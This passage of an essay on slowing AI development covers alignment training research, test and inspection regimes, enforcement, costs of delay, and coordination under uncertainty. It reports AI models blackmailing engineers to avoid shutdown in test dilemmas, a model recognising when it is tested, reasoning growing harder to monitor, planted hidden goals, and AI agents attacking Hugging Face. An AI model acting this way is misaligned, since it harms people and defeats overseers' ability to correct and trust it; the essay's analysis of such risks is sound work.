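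Other methods have worked better. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing the principles they were supposed to follow before training them to behave well. This substantially reduced harmful actions in tests. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which models had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. Training older Claude models to advise people on ethical problems cut the models' misbehaviour on one such test to about zero. Training them on cases very similar to the test improved their scores on that test but not on separate audits.

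Explaining the reasons for good behaviour therefore seems to work better than drilling the right answers, but nobody knows how broadly this holds. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Researchers are also losing one of their best ways to notice problems, which is to read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team at Anthropic once aimed mainly to understand completely how models work, but now gives more attention to research that could help within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already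 made a similar change, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains. Favoring near-term research is reasonable during a race, but a long slowdown would give the more ambitious research a better chance to succeed.

The Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano has returned to lead, has an ambitious aim. It wants to explain a model's workings well enough to predict what the model will do in new situations, including ones where it might stop answering truthfully. At present, the only way to find out how often a model will solve a certain type of maths problem is to run it and count. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano gives the work about a 10% chance of fully succeeding before AI makes the centre's researchers obsolete.

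Christiano also estimates a 20 to 30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. Even if the methods hold, companies might apply them badly. Reed's interview with Irving presents a similar view, that the companies' plans might work but lack compelling evidence for the step from human-level to superhuman AI.

How long a slowdown needs to last depends partly on who does the alignment research. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) argues that human alignment researchers are so scarce and slow that a hard version of the problem could take them a very long time. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, would rather use the time to make AI systems trustworthy enough to do most of the research. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban, would rather first make humans more intelligent,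 which Carlsmith expects to take more than a decade. A three-year agreement might therefore be very useful for Carlsmith's plan but nearly useless for theirs.

### How would anyone know when to resume?

Toby Ord prefers a moratorium to a pause because it would require the people who want to build superintelligence to persuade everyone else. He thinks the burden belongs with them because they would be imposing an enormous risk on strangers. He also thinks it would be extraordinarily hard to justify building superintelligence if less than half of humanity wanted it.

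Ord has not settled what to limit. It could be what AI can do, how much it improves each year, or how much computing goes into using AI for AI research. He accepts that a moratorium could leave many developers waiting just below the limit, ready to race when it lifts. But the moratorium might also get easier to maintain as people became used to it and investors put their money elsewhere.

Somebody would still have to write down the conditions for ending the slowdown. Lord Hunt's two conditions, scientific consensus and clear public support, were also in the motion for Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball Debate*. A government could measure public support with a vote, but "scientific consensus" is much vaguer. If 95% of researchers were satisfied but the other 5% included the people who had found the last serious flaw, it would be unwise to go ahead.

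A safety test would be more precise, but a model might pass it for the wrong reason. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour, but had also become much better at noticing when it was being tested.

Even if a model could not tell that it was being tested, ordinary testing would be too weak to show that it was safe. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 clean tests, the rate could still be one in a thousand, so a model taking a million important actions a day might fail at a thousand of them. The tests would also provide little evidence about how a model would behave in the rare situation where it had a real opportunity to seize power, because nobody can safely create that situation thousands of times.

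It may be better to test the inspectors. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. A resumption rule could require inspectors to find nearly all such planted faults before anyone trusted their verdict on a new model. This test would be much harder to pass by accident, though passing it would not prove that inspectors could find a fault nobody had thought to plant.

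Inspectors would then need access to a company's most valuable secrets. A national regulator can read these and keep them from competitors, but an international body would employ people from rival countries. Carlsmith points out that any leaked method could speed up a secret project and shorten the slowdown. This makes approving new AI harder than forbidding it. An agreement that only forbids new AI would postpone the hardest negotiation, perhaps until the agreement is already failing.

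Carlsmith favors limits that apply again at each new level of ability, with a realistic way to satisfy them each time, over one long pause followed by an unrestricted race. He opposes requiring something like a formal proof of safety, because other dangers continue during the wait. His approach is compatible with Ord's moratorium if each step is prohibited until the developer has made its case for taking it.

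### Could enforcement become a danger of its own?

A strict agreement could put too much power in too few hands, which is Carlsmith's main worry about restraint. This risk is much smaller within a country. The US Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft without building any, and America still has more than one aircraft manufacturer. But no neutral body has that kind of authority over the United States and China. Governments might therefore merge all advanced AI work into one international project, or one country might use military superiority to enforce the rules on everyone else. Whoever ran such a system would control the strongest AI in the world and could forbid anyone else to build a rival.

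Restraint can also fail in less dramatic ways. Democracies might slow down more than dictatorships and lose their lead. Bostrom adds that a ban with an exemption for national security would move AI from companies to armies, where fewer people could see what it was doing. A badly written law might add paperwork without reducing the risk, and people might then resist a better one.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom also considers how far surveillance might have to go. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI would analyse the recordings and alert officers to anyone who seemed to be preparing a weapon. If a single person could destroy a city with household materials, a society might need something like this to survive, but the same system would be very useful to a dictator.

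Controls on nuclear material are far less intrusive. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one bomb, so its inspectors can concentrate on the places that hold such material. They weigh it, seal containers, install cameras and compare their measurements with official records. They don't need to read physicists' letters. The inspections cost about €150 million a year across more than 180 countries, far less than one large AI data centre. Inspectors could count advanced AI chips in a similar way.

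Countries can sometimes prove they have given something up without letting inspectors in. Under arms treaties, the United States cut up old bombers and left the pieces in the open, where Russian satellites could photograph them. Ord suggests rivals could destroy matching numbers of AI chips.

Nuclear inspections have failed too. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly at a site that inspectors regularly visited. They missed it because they mostly checked what Iraq had declared. Many countries later agreed to let inspectors visit more places and take samples from the surroundings, which can reveal traces of undeclared uranium work.

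The comparison with nuclear inspection holds for chips but not for ideas. Carlsmith thinks it would take much more frightening surveillance to be highly confident that nobody was secretly improving AI methods than to control chips. As methods improved, inspectors who started with large data centres might also have to inspect small offices and eventually homes. The longer a slowdown relied on chip controls alone, the more its monitoring would resemble Bostrom's tags rather than nuclear inspection, which is a strong reason to use the early years well.

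Racing can also concentrate power, since a single company or government might win. Carlsmith suggests dividing authority among independent bodies, requiring them to publish what they do, and having their powers expire unless governments renew them. These safeguards would help, but nobody has tried them on an institution with this much power over rival states.

### What does waiting cost?

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and Bostrom argues that any decision to delay superintelligence has to take these deaths into account. The number superintelligence could prevent is very uncertain. In his main model, success cuts yearly mortality by 97%, from 2.5% to about 0.07%, but this requires medicine to defeat ageing. About three quarters of deaths come from conditions such as heart disease, cancer and diabetes, many of them closely tied to age, so AI that only cured infections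 would save far fewer people.

Delaying AI would also delay any medical benefits, even though new treatments would take years to test and distribute. Suppose AI would eventually prevent half of all deaths, after twenty years of gradual improvement. If it arrived a year late, each stage would also come a year late, and about 31 million more people would die in total.

The same calculation should include the deaths from a failed launch. Counting only the 8.2 billion people alive today, not future generations, lowering the chance that AI kills everyone by one percentage point saves 82 million lives on average. Even if a year's delay meant losing all 62 million lives, it would be worthwhile if it reduced that chance by more than about 0.76 percentage points.

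Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5% is too high, because only about 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. Bostrom's figure spreads deaths evenly over the years people have left, but most will come later, when people are old. In the earlier example, where Bostrom's formula gave a best delay of eight months, a rate of 0.75% would raise it to about 11 years. That is somewhat too long, since people would become more likely to die as they aged during the wait. Still, with a more realistic death rate, Bostrom's method supports a slowdown lasting years in this example, even for people who care only about those alive today.

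A slowdown also would not have to stop medical progress. Researchers could keep using existing AI and build specialised systems for designing drugs, though Carlsmith is less hopeful that specialised AI could provide most of the benefits of superintelligence. In Kokotajlo's Plan A, as Rodriguez and Cox describe it, economic growth still roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. That forecast may be far too high, but it shows that some supporters of a slowdown expect very rapid change to continue.

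Many people also fear that a temporary halt would become permanent. Governments might postpone resuming each time the date arrived, which Bostrom compares to a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but keeps waiting another minute. The people in charge might always be fairly healthy and expect to live for decades, so waiting would always suit them, while the old and sick people who would have benefited from going ahead died. Bostrom thinks that competition would probably prevent endless delay, but that a single worldwide authority might have no competitors.

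*Deconfusing pauses* argues that a moratorium of years or decades could be very good, but that a permanent one would be an existential catastrophe. Under a permanent ban, governments would have to restrict more and more research, because scientific advances would make superintelligence easier to build. Carlsmith doubts that such a ban is possible, because enforcement would be too imperfect.

An expiry date would prevent a permanent ban, but development would then resume whether or not it was safe, which is Ord's objection to a pause. A treaty could instead schedule votes, for example every three years, and require governments to publish the evidence and their reasons each time. The ban would continue if a vote failed, but nobody could extend it simply by avoiding the subject.

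### Which protections would people still have to build?

Extra time reduces existing dangers only if people use it to build defences. Bostrom's 2002 proposal, differential technological development, calls for this as well as for slowing dangerous technologies. Building such defences depends on finding technologies that help defenders much more than attackers.

Disease surveillance is a good example. If an epidemic doubles every three days, a country that responds three weeks earlier faces about 1/128 as many cases at the start of its response. An American programme that tests volunteers arriving at airports found one variant of the Covid-19 virus 43 days before anyone else in North America reported it.

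The United States has spent roughly $125 million a year on testing sewage for diseases. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that Covid-19 would cost the country about $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad came once a century, preventing 0.1% of the damage would more than pay for the testing. But most of this testing looks for known diseases. Finding an unfamiliar engineered virus would require sequencing everything in the sample, which costs more.

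Early warning also helps only if people act on it. South Korea and the United States confirmed their first Covid-19 cases at almost the same time. By the end of 2020, the disease had killed about sixty times as many people per capita in the United States as in South Korea. The countries differed in many ways, but South Korea's rapid testing and tracing very probably saved many lives.

Screening DNA orders helps defenders even more clearly, because it inconveniences very few honest customers. The non-profit SecureDNA offers its screening system to suppliers free, although staff still have to investigate suspicious orders. If suppliers with 80% of the market screen their orders, they will probably catch a careless attacker, but a careful one will buy from the other 20%. Getting the last few suppliers to screen could therefore be worth more than all the earlier progress.

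Screening also has to keep improving. In 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported that they had used AI to redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software missed many of them. They warned the software's developers before publishing, which gave the developers time to repair it. The updated programs caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. A slowdown in AI for biology would give developers more time to fix such gaps, but someone would still have to look for them.

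Even when a protection is available, people may not use it. In March 2017, Microsoft released a free fix for a flaw in Windows. Fifty-nine days later, the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disrupt about a third of England's hospital trusts, at an estimated cost of £92 million. The hospitals could have protected themselves with measures that were already available, by installing the update or blocking the attack at their firewalls.

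AI has made it much cheaper to write fixes for software flaws. In the final of a 2025 competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA, AI systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws and fixed 43, at an average of about $152 per task. But the security company Bitsight found that organisations took a median of 174 days to deal with flaws that attackers were already known to be using, and 621 days for others. Unless organisations apply fixes sooner, finding flaws faster will mostly add to the backlog of repairs.

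Installing every update immediately is risky too. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. Hospitals and power companies therefore need spare systems to test updates on and enough staff to install them quickly. Governments could pay for both now, whether or not they agree to slow AI down.

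## How should people act when they cannot tell whether the point has passed?

Governments and companies may have to decide whether to slow AI without knowing whether that would still help. In an October 2026 Time essay, Irving argues that several of the most basic disputes about AI safety will probably stay unresolved until it is too late to change course. He says his 50% estimate of the chance of extinction reflects how much is still unsettled, and he doesn't claim it is precise. He thinks people's actions over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, so he wants a pause now, without waiting for experts to agree.

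In his interview with Reed, he gave one reason for expecting the answers to come late. All the evidence about how AI behaves comes from systems that are still worse than people in important ways, and he expects a sudden change when they become better than their human supervisors. He saw a small version of this around 2022 at DeepMind, where he worked on Sparrow, a chatbot trained to answer factual questions without saying racist things. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it still answered questions properly but would write horribly racist poems.

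The team could retrain Sparrow, but a bad enough failure in a superintelligence might leave nobody able to correct it. Some signs of a point of no return, such as a failed attempt to shut AI agents down, would also appear only after it had passed.

### When is slowing worth the gamble?

Let p be the chance that slowing is already useless. If slowing still works, suppose it lowers the risk of catastrophe by B percentage points, after subtracting any risk it adds. If it is useless, it raises the risk by C points, for instance by prolonging exposure to other dangers. Slowing is worthwhile when

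(1 − p) × B > p × C

or, rearranged, when p is below B ÷ (B + C).

Suppose slowing down would lower the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points if it is not too late, and raise it by 1 point if it is. Slowing is then worthwhile until the probability that it is too late reaches about 91%. The 1-point increase is roughly what ten extra years would add at the background hazard of 0.1% a year used in earlier examples. Someone who was 80% sure that it was too late should still choose to slow down, because that would lower the expected risk by 1.2 points.

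The answer changes if slowing costs more, or if the same effort could go to protection instead, such as vaccines and better computer security. In the last column of this table, protection is assumed to lower the risk by 3 points whether or not it is too late to slow down.

| Cost if slowing is useless | Slowing beats doing nothing if p is below | Slowing beats protection if p is below |
|---|---|---|
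| 1 point | 91% | 64% |
| 2 points | 83% | 58% |
| 5 points | 67% | 47% |
| 10 points | 50% | 35% |
| 30 points | 25% | 18% |

People disagree a great deal about how much harm a pause would do. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on investors' enthusiasm, which would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably bring an AI winter (a long period of little investment or progress). wolajacy also thinks that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. Anyone who thought never building it was as bad as extinction, and that a pause had a 10% chance of causing that outcome, would add 10 points to the pause's expected harm, which would cancel its whole benefit even if p were zero.

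Katja Grace thinks the harm from too much regulation is tiny compared with the harm from too little. She compares the worry that development would never restart to a person on fire who refuses to be put out for fear of never getting warm again. The comparison is fair if the danger is as obvious as a fire, which wolajacy disputes.

Governments rarely have to choose between slowing and protection, since different people inspect chips and test sewage. Splitting effort between the two can also achieve more than putting it all into one. Suppose p is 50% and C is 1, so that slowing is worth 4.5 points and protection 3. If half the effort achieves 70% of the result in each case, doing both is worth about 5.3 points. But half a campaign for a treaty might achieve nothing, and then it would be better to concentrate on either slowing or protection.

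The rule also has different implications for a government that can order a slowdown and for people who can only campaign for one. With the same numbers, a campaign with a 10% chance of success is worth 0.45 points. The campaigners might do more good by working on protection, even though the government should order a slowdown.

### Can believing it is too late make it true?

A campaign's chance of success depends partly on how likely people think it is to succeed. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* describes situations in which a large polluter has good reason to cut its emissions if it is confident that enough others will do the same, because their combined cuts would prevent a catastrophe. Economists call this a coordination game.

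Suppose two countries each gain 6 units if both slow AI, a country that slows alone loses 4, and a country that races gains nothing either way. A country does better to slow if it thinks the other is more than 40% likely to slow. If both put the chance at 50%, both slow. If commentators persuade them that it is only 30%, both race, and the commentators turn out to be right even though nothing about AI has changed.

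Pessimism can therefore prevent a slowdown, or delay it until it is too late to help. If catastrophe is already unavoidable, pessimism does not affect whether it happens, because cooperation could not prevent it.

Preparing for a slowdown to fail can have a similar effect. Alexander's backup plan, a last-minute joint stop by the safety-minded companies, works better if they are far ahead. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this is in practice the same as an openly nationalist race, because under both plans the supposed good guys are meant to build powerful AI first. A rival would struggle to tell the two plans apart and might speed up in response to either.

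Alexander is worried about the opposite mistake. He uses "SURA" ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness") to name the view that safety-minded companies must stop, and their worried employees quit, with no plan for what happens if everyone else carries on. He thinks this gives up the backup plan for at most a tiny increase in the chance of a global pause. If the race continued, the companies left in the lead might be the ones least interested in safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, points out that Alexander still supports a global pause, so the practical disagreement is smaller than it looks. But Mowshowitz thinks people need a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone.

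A company could also stop without giving up the backup plan. Irving (2026) suggests in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that a leading company pause its work on stronger models, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if others don't follow. The company would lose some of its lead but keep its researchers. Irving admits that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its pause was influencing anyone, and companies don't usually act on evidence like that.

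### What happens when nobody can see the threshold?

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested whether people would cooperate to avoid a simulated catastrophe. In Magdeburg, Germany, 400 students played for real money in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten poker chips that cost 10 cents each and ten more that cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each group member 5 cents. If the group contributed too few chips, every member lost about €15.

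Some groups knew that they needed 150 chips. Others knew only that the number was between 100 and 200, and that a computerised spinning wheel would choose it after they had contributed. In half the groups of each kind, the wheel also set the loss, between €10 and €20. Before contributing, players proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but nobody had to keep a pledge.

| What players knew in advance | Average group contribution | Groups that avoided the loss |
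|---|---|---|
| Exact threshold and exact loss | 151 chips | 8 of 10 |
| Exact threshold only | 156 chips | 10 of 10 |
| Exact loss only | 77 chips | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 80 chips | 0 of 10 |

Groups still cooperated when they were unsure how large the loss would be, but cooperation collapsed when they were unsure of the threshold. Sixteen of the 20 groups that didn't know the threshold contributed so little that they were certain to lose. The other four had at least an 80% chance of losing, and all four lost.

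These groups also proposed higher targets than the rest, about 167 chips on average, but then contributed fewer than half that many. About four in five of their members gave less than they had pledged, compared with one in 50 when the threshold was known. In both of the groups that failed despite knowing the threshold, a single player had broken a pledge.

The players' incentives explain most of this. Suppose a group needs exactly 150 chips and nine members have given 15 each. The last member can avoid losing €15 by spending €6 on 15 chips. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. The buyer gains 15 cents from that reduction, plus the 5-cent payment, but the chip costs €1 once the cheap ones are gone. The chip is worth €2 to the whole group, so each player would prefer that someone else buy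 it.

Barrett and Dannenberg's later paper, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, predicted that cooperation would succeed when uncertainty about the threshold is small and fail when it is large, with a sharp line between the two. Their experiments strongly supported this. With the payoffs from the first game, the last chips are worth buying only if the range of possible thresholds is no wider than about 15 chips.

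*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* discusses early warnings as a possible remedy. But a warning has to be very precise to change what people do, since halving the range from 100 chips to 50 would raise a chip's value to its buyer only from 20 cents to 35. The paper also reports that people cooperate more when a threshold is uncertain than when there is none, so telling them about a possible point of no return can help even if nobody can say where it is.

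### Would governments and companies behave like the students?

Climate negotiations have gone much as the experiment would suggest. In 2009 countries agreed in Copenhagen that warming should stay below 2 °C, then pledged cuts too small to keep it there. Barrett told Climate Central that countries have an incentive to do too little unless uncertainty about the threshold is close to zero, which he thinks will never happen. But the talks are weak evidence that uncertainty was the cause, because cutting emissions was also expensive and countries disagreed about who should pay.

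The students each made one decision, as equals, with no way to punish anyone who broke a pledge, whereas governments negotiate for years, can inspect each other and can retaliate.

AI also has fewer important players. If two players shared all the gains and losses of a ten-person group, an extra chip would be worth €1 to its buyer, exactly what it costs. A larger loss would also help. With ten players and a threshold that could fall anywhere between 100 and 200, the chip would be worth buying if each player stood to lose more than €95. A government that expected AI to kill everyone might therefore hold back even without knowing when the danger would come.

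But all the students agreed that the catastrophe was real, and a student who held back chips saved only a few euros. Governments and companies disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, and the winner of a race might gain enormous wealth or military power. These differences make cooperation on AI harder than in the experiment, and nobody knows whether they outweigh the advantage of having fewer players.

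Barrett and Dannenberg recommend treaties that do not depend on fear of a threshold. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out. MARPOL, a treaty on pollution from ships, used technical standards for oil tankers that became more worthwhile for each country as others adopted them. Similarly, governments could sell advanced AI chips only to countries that accept inspections. Countries would then have a strong reason to join, however far away superintelligence was.

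A treaty can also set a clear limit, such as a maximum size for training runs, where no clear natural limit exists. Everyone would know that slightly exceeding the treaty's limit was unlikely to cause a disaster by itself, so other countries would have to penalize violations.

### Limits that adapt to the evidence

A limit can change as people learn more. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a company that is expanding a technology which may turn out to be good or bad. People can learn about the technology by expanding it and seeing what happens, or by waiting while research continues and side effects have time to appear. Expanding is risky because the company cannot reverse it, while waiting delays the benefits.

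Suppose a technology has a 70% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 30% chance of doing 200 units of harm, and nobody can withdraw it once it is in use. Releasing it now is worth 10 units on average. If a year's delay reduces the gain to 90 but reveals whether the technology is safe, waiting is worth 63 on average, because people can release it only if it is safe. If the year reveals nothing, releasing it afterwards is worth only 3 on average.

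In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the company is too willing to take risks because it receives too much of the gains or bears too little of the harm. The regulator works out how quickly it would expand the technology if it were in charge, using only what it knows, and makes that the company's maximum speed. It then raises or holds the limit as evidence arrives.

This rule provably gives the regulator the best possible guarantee in the worst case, even if the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or exactly what it wants. If the company knows nothing extra, the worst it can do is follow the regulator's preferred path. If it chooses to go slower, it has probably seen bad news, and since it is keener on risk than society is, society would want it to slow down too. Under certain technical conditions, this is also the only rule with that guarantee that the regulator would never have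 reason to replace later, so companies couldn't gain by waiting for the regulator to change its mind.

Koh and Sanguanmoo model a single company with a limit it cannot break, so they leave out rival countries and secret projects. They also don't say where the limit should be, who should set it or how anyone would enforce it.

An adaptive limit also depends on evidence arriving in time. If Irving is right that tests on today's models reveal little about superintelligence, a regulator that raises the limit whenever nothing has gone wrong could allow a disaster without seeing a warning. Putting the burden of proof on developers, as Ord suggests, would be safer, but it could delay useful systems for years if good evidence is hard to produce.

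Gan compares two kinds of rule that respond differently to new evidence. One fixes the share of compute that goes to safety research, which makes the delay predictable but leaves the risk higher if the research turns out to be unproductive. The other fixes the maximum risk, so the delay grows if the research is unproductive. Under the second rule, better evidence reduces what customers lose. Proving that the research is as productive as assumed, rather than 69% of that productivity, as in the earlier example, would cut their loss from 13% of five years' value to 4.1%.

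### Is it better to wait for a warning?

Waiting avoids the harm of a useless slowdown, but the warning may come too late or never come. Suppose again that p is 50%, B is 10 and C is 1. Slowing at once lowers the expected risk by 4.5 points. If people instead slow down only after a warning that it would help, they lower the expected risk by 5 points times the chance that the warning comes in time and they act on it. Waiting is therefore better only if that chance is above 90%.

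If a useless slowdown does 5 points of harm, the chance of a timely warning needs to be only 50% for waiting to do as well as acting at once. But this assumes that a later slowdown works as well as an early one. If it works half as well, waiting is no better than acting at once even if a timely warning is certain.

Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 call for a six-month pause looks premature in hindsight, because stronger models had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a lot. They published this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A good outcome is also weak evidence that going ahead without a pause was wise, because a gamble with a 5% risk of disaster usually turns out fine.

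Even a real warning may not lead to action. The Hugging Face attack helped persuade Amodei that it was time to slow down, but the American government still refused. Governments could make waiting less dangerous by agreeing in advance which events would trigger a slowdown and who would order it. Carlsmith treats the ability to measure risk and the ability to restrain development as separate needs. A trigger requires both, because detecting danger doesn't help if nobody can stop the work.

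Irving told Reed that governments should work on three things at once: defences that any country can build alone, a pause of at least a few months when someone is about to train a very dangerous model, and a treaty for a longer slowdown. Even the short pause could help, because it could let developers use safer methods that are two to ten times slower and would be very hard to justify during a race.
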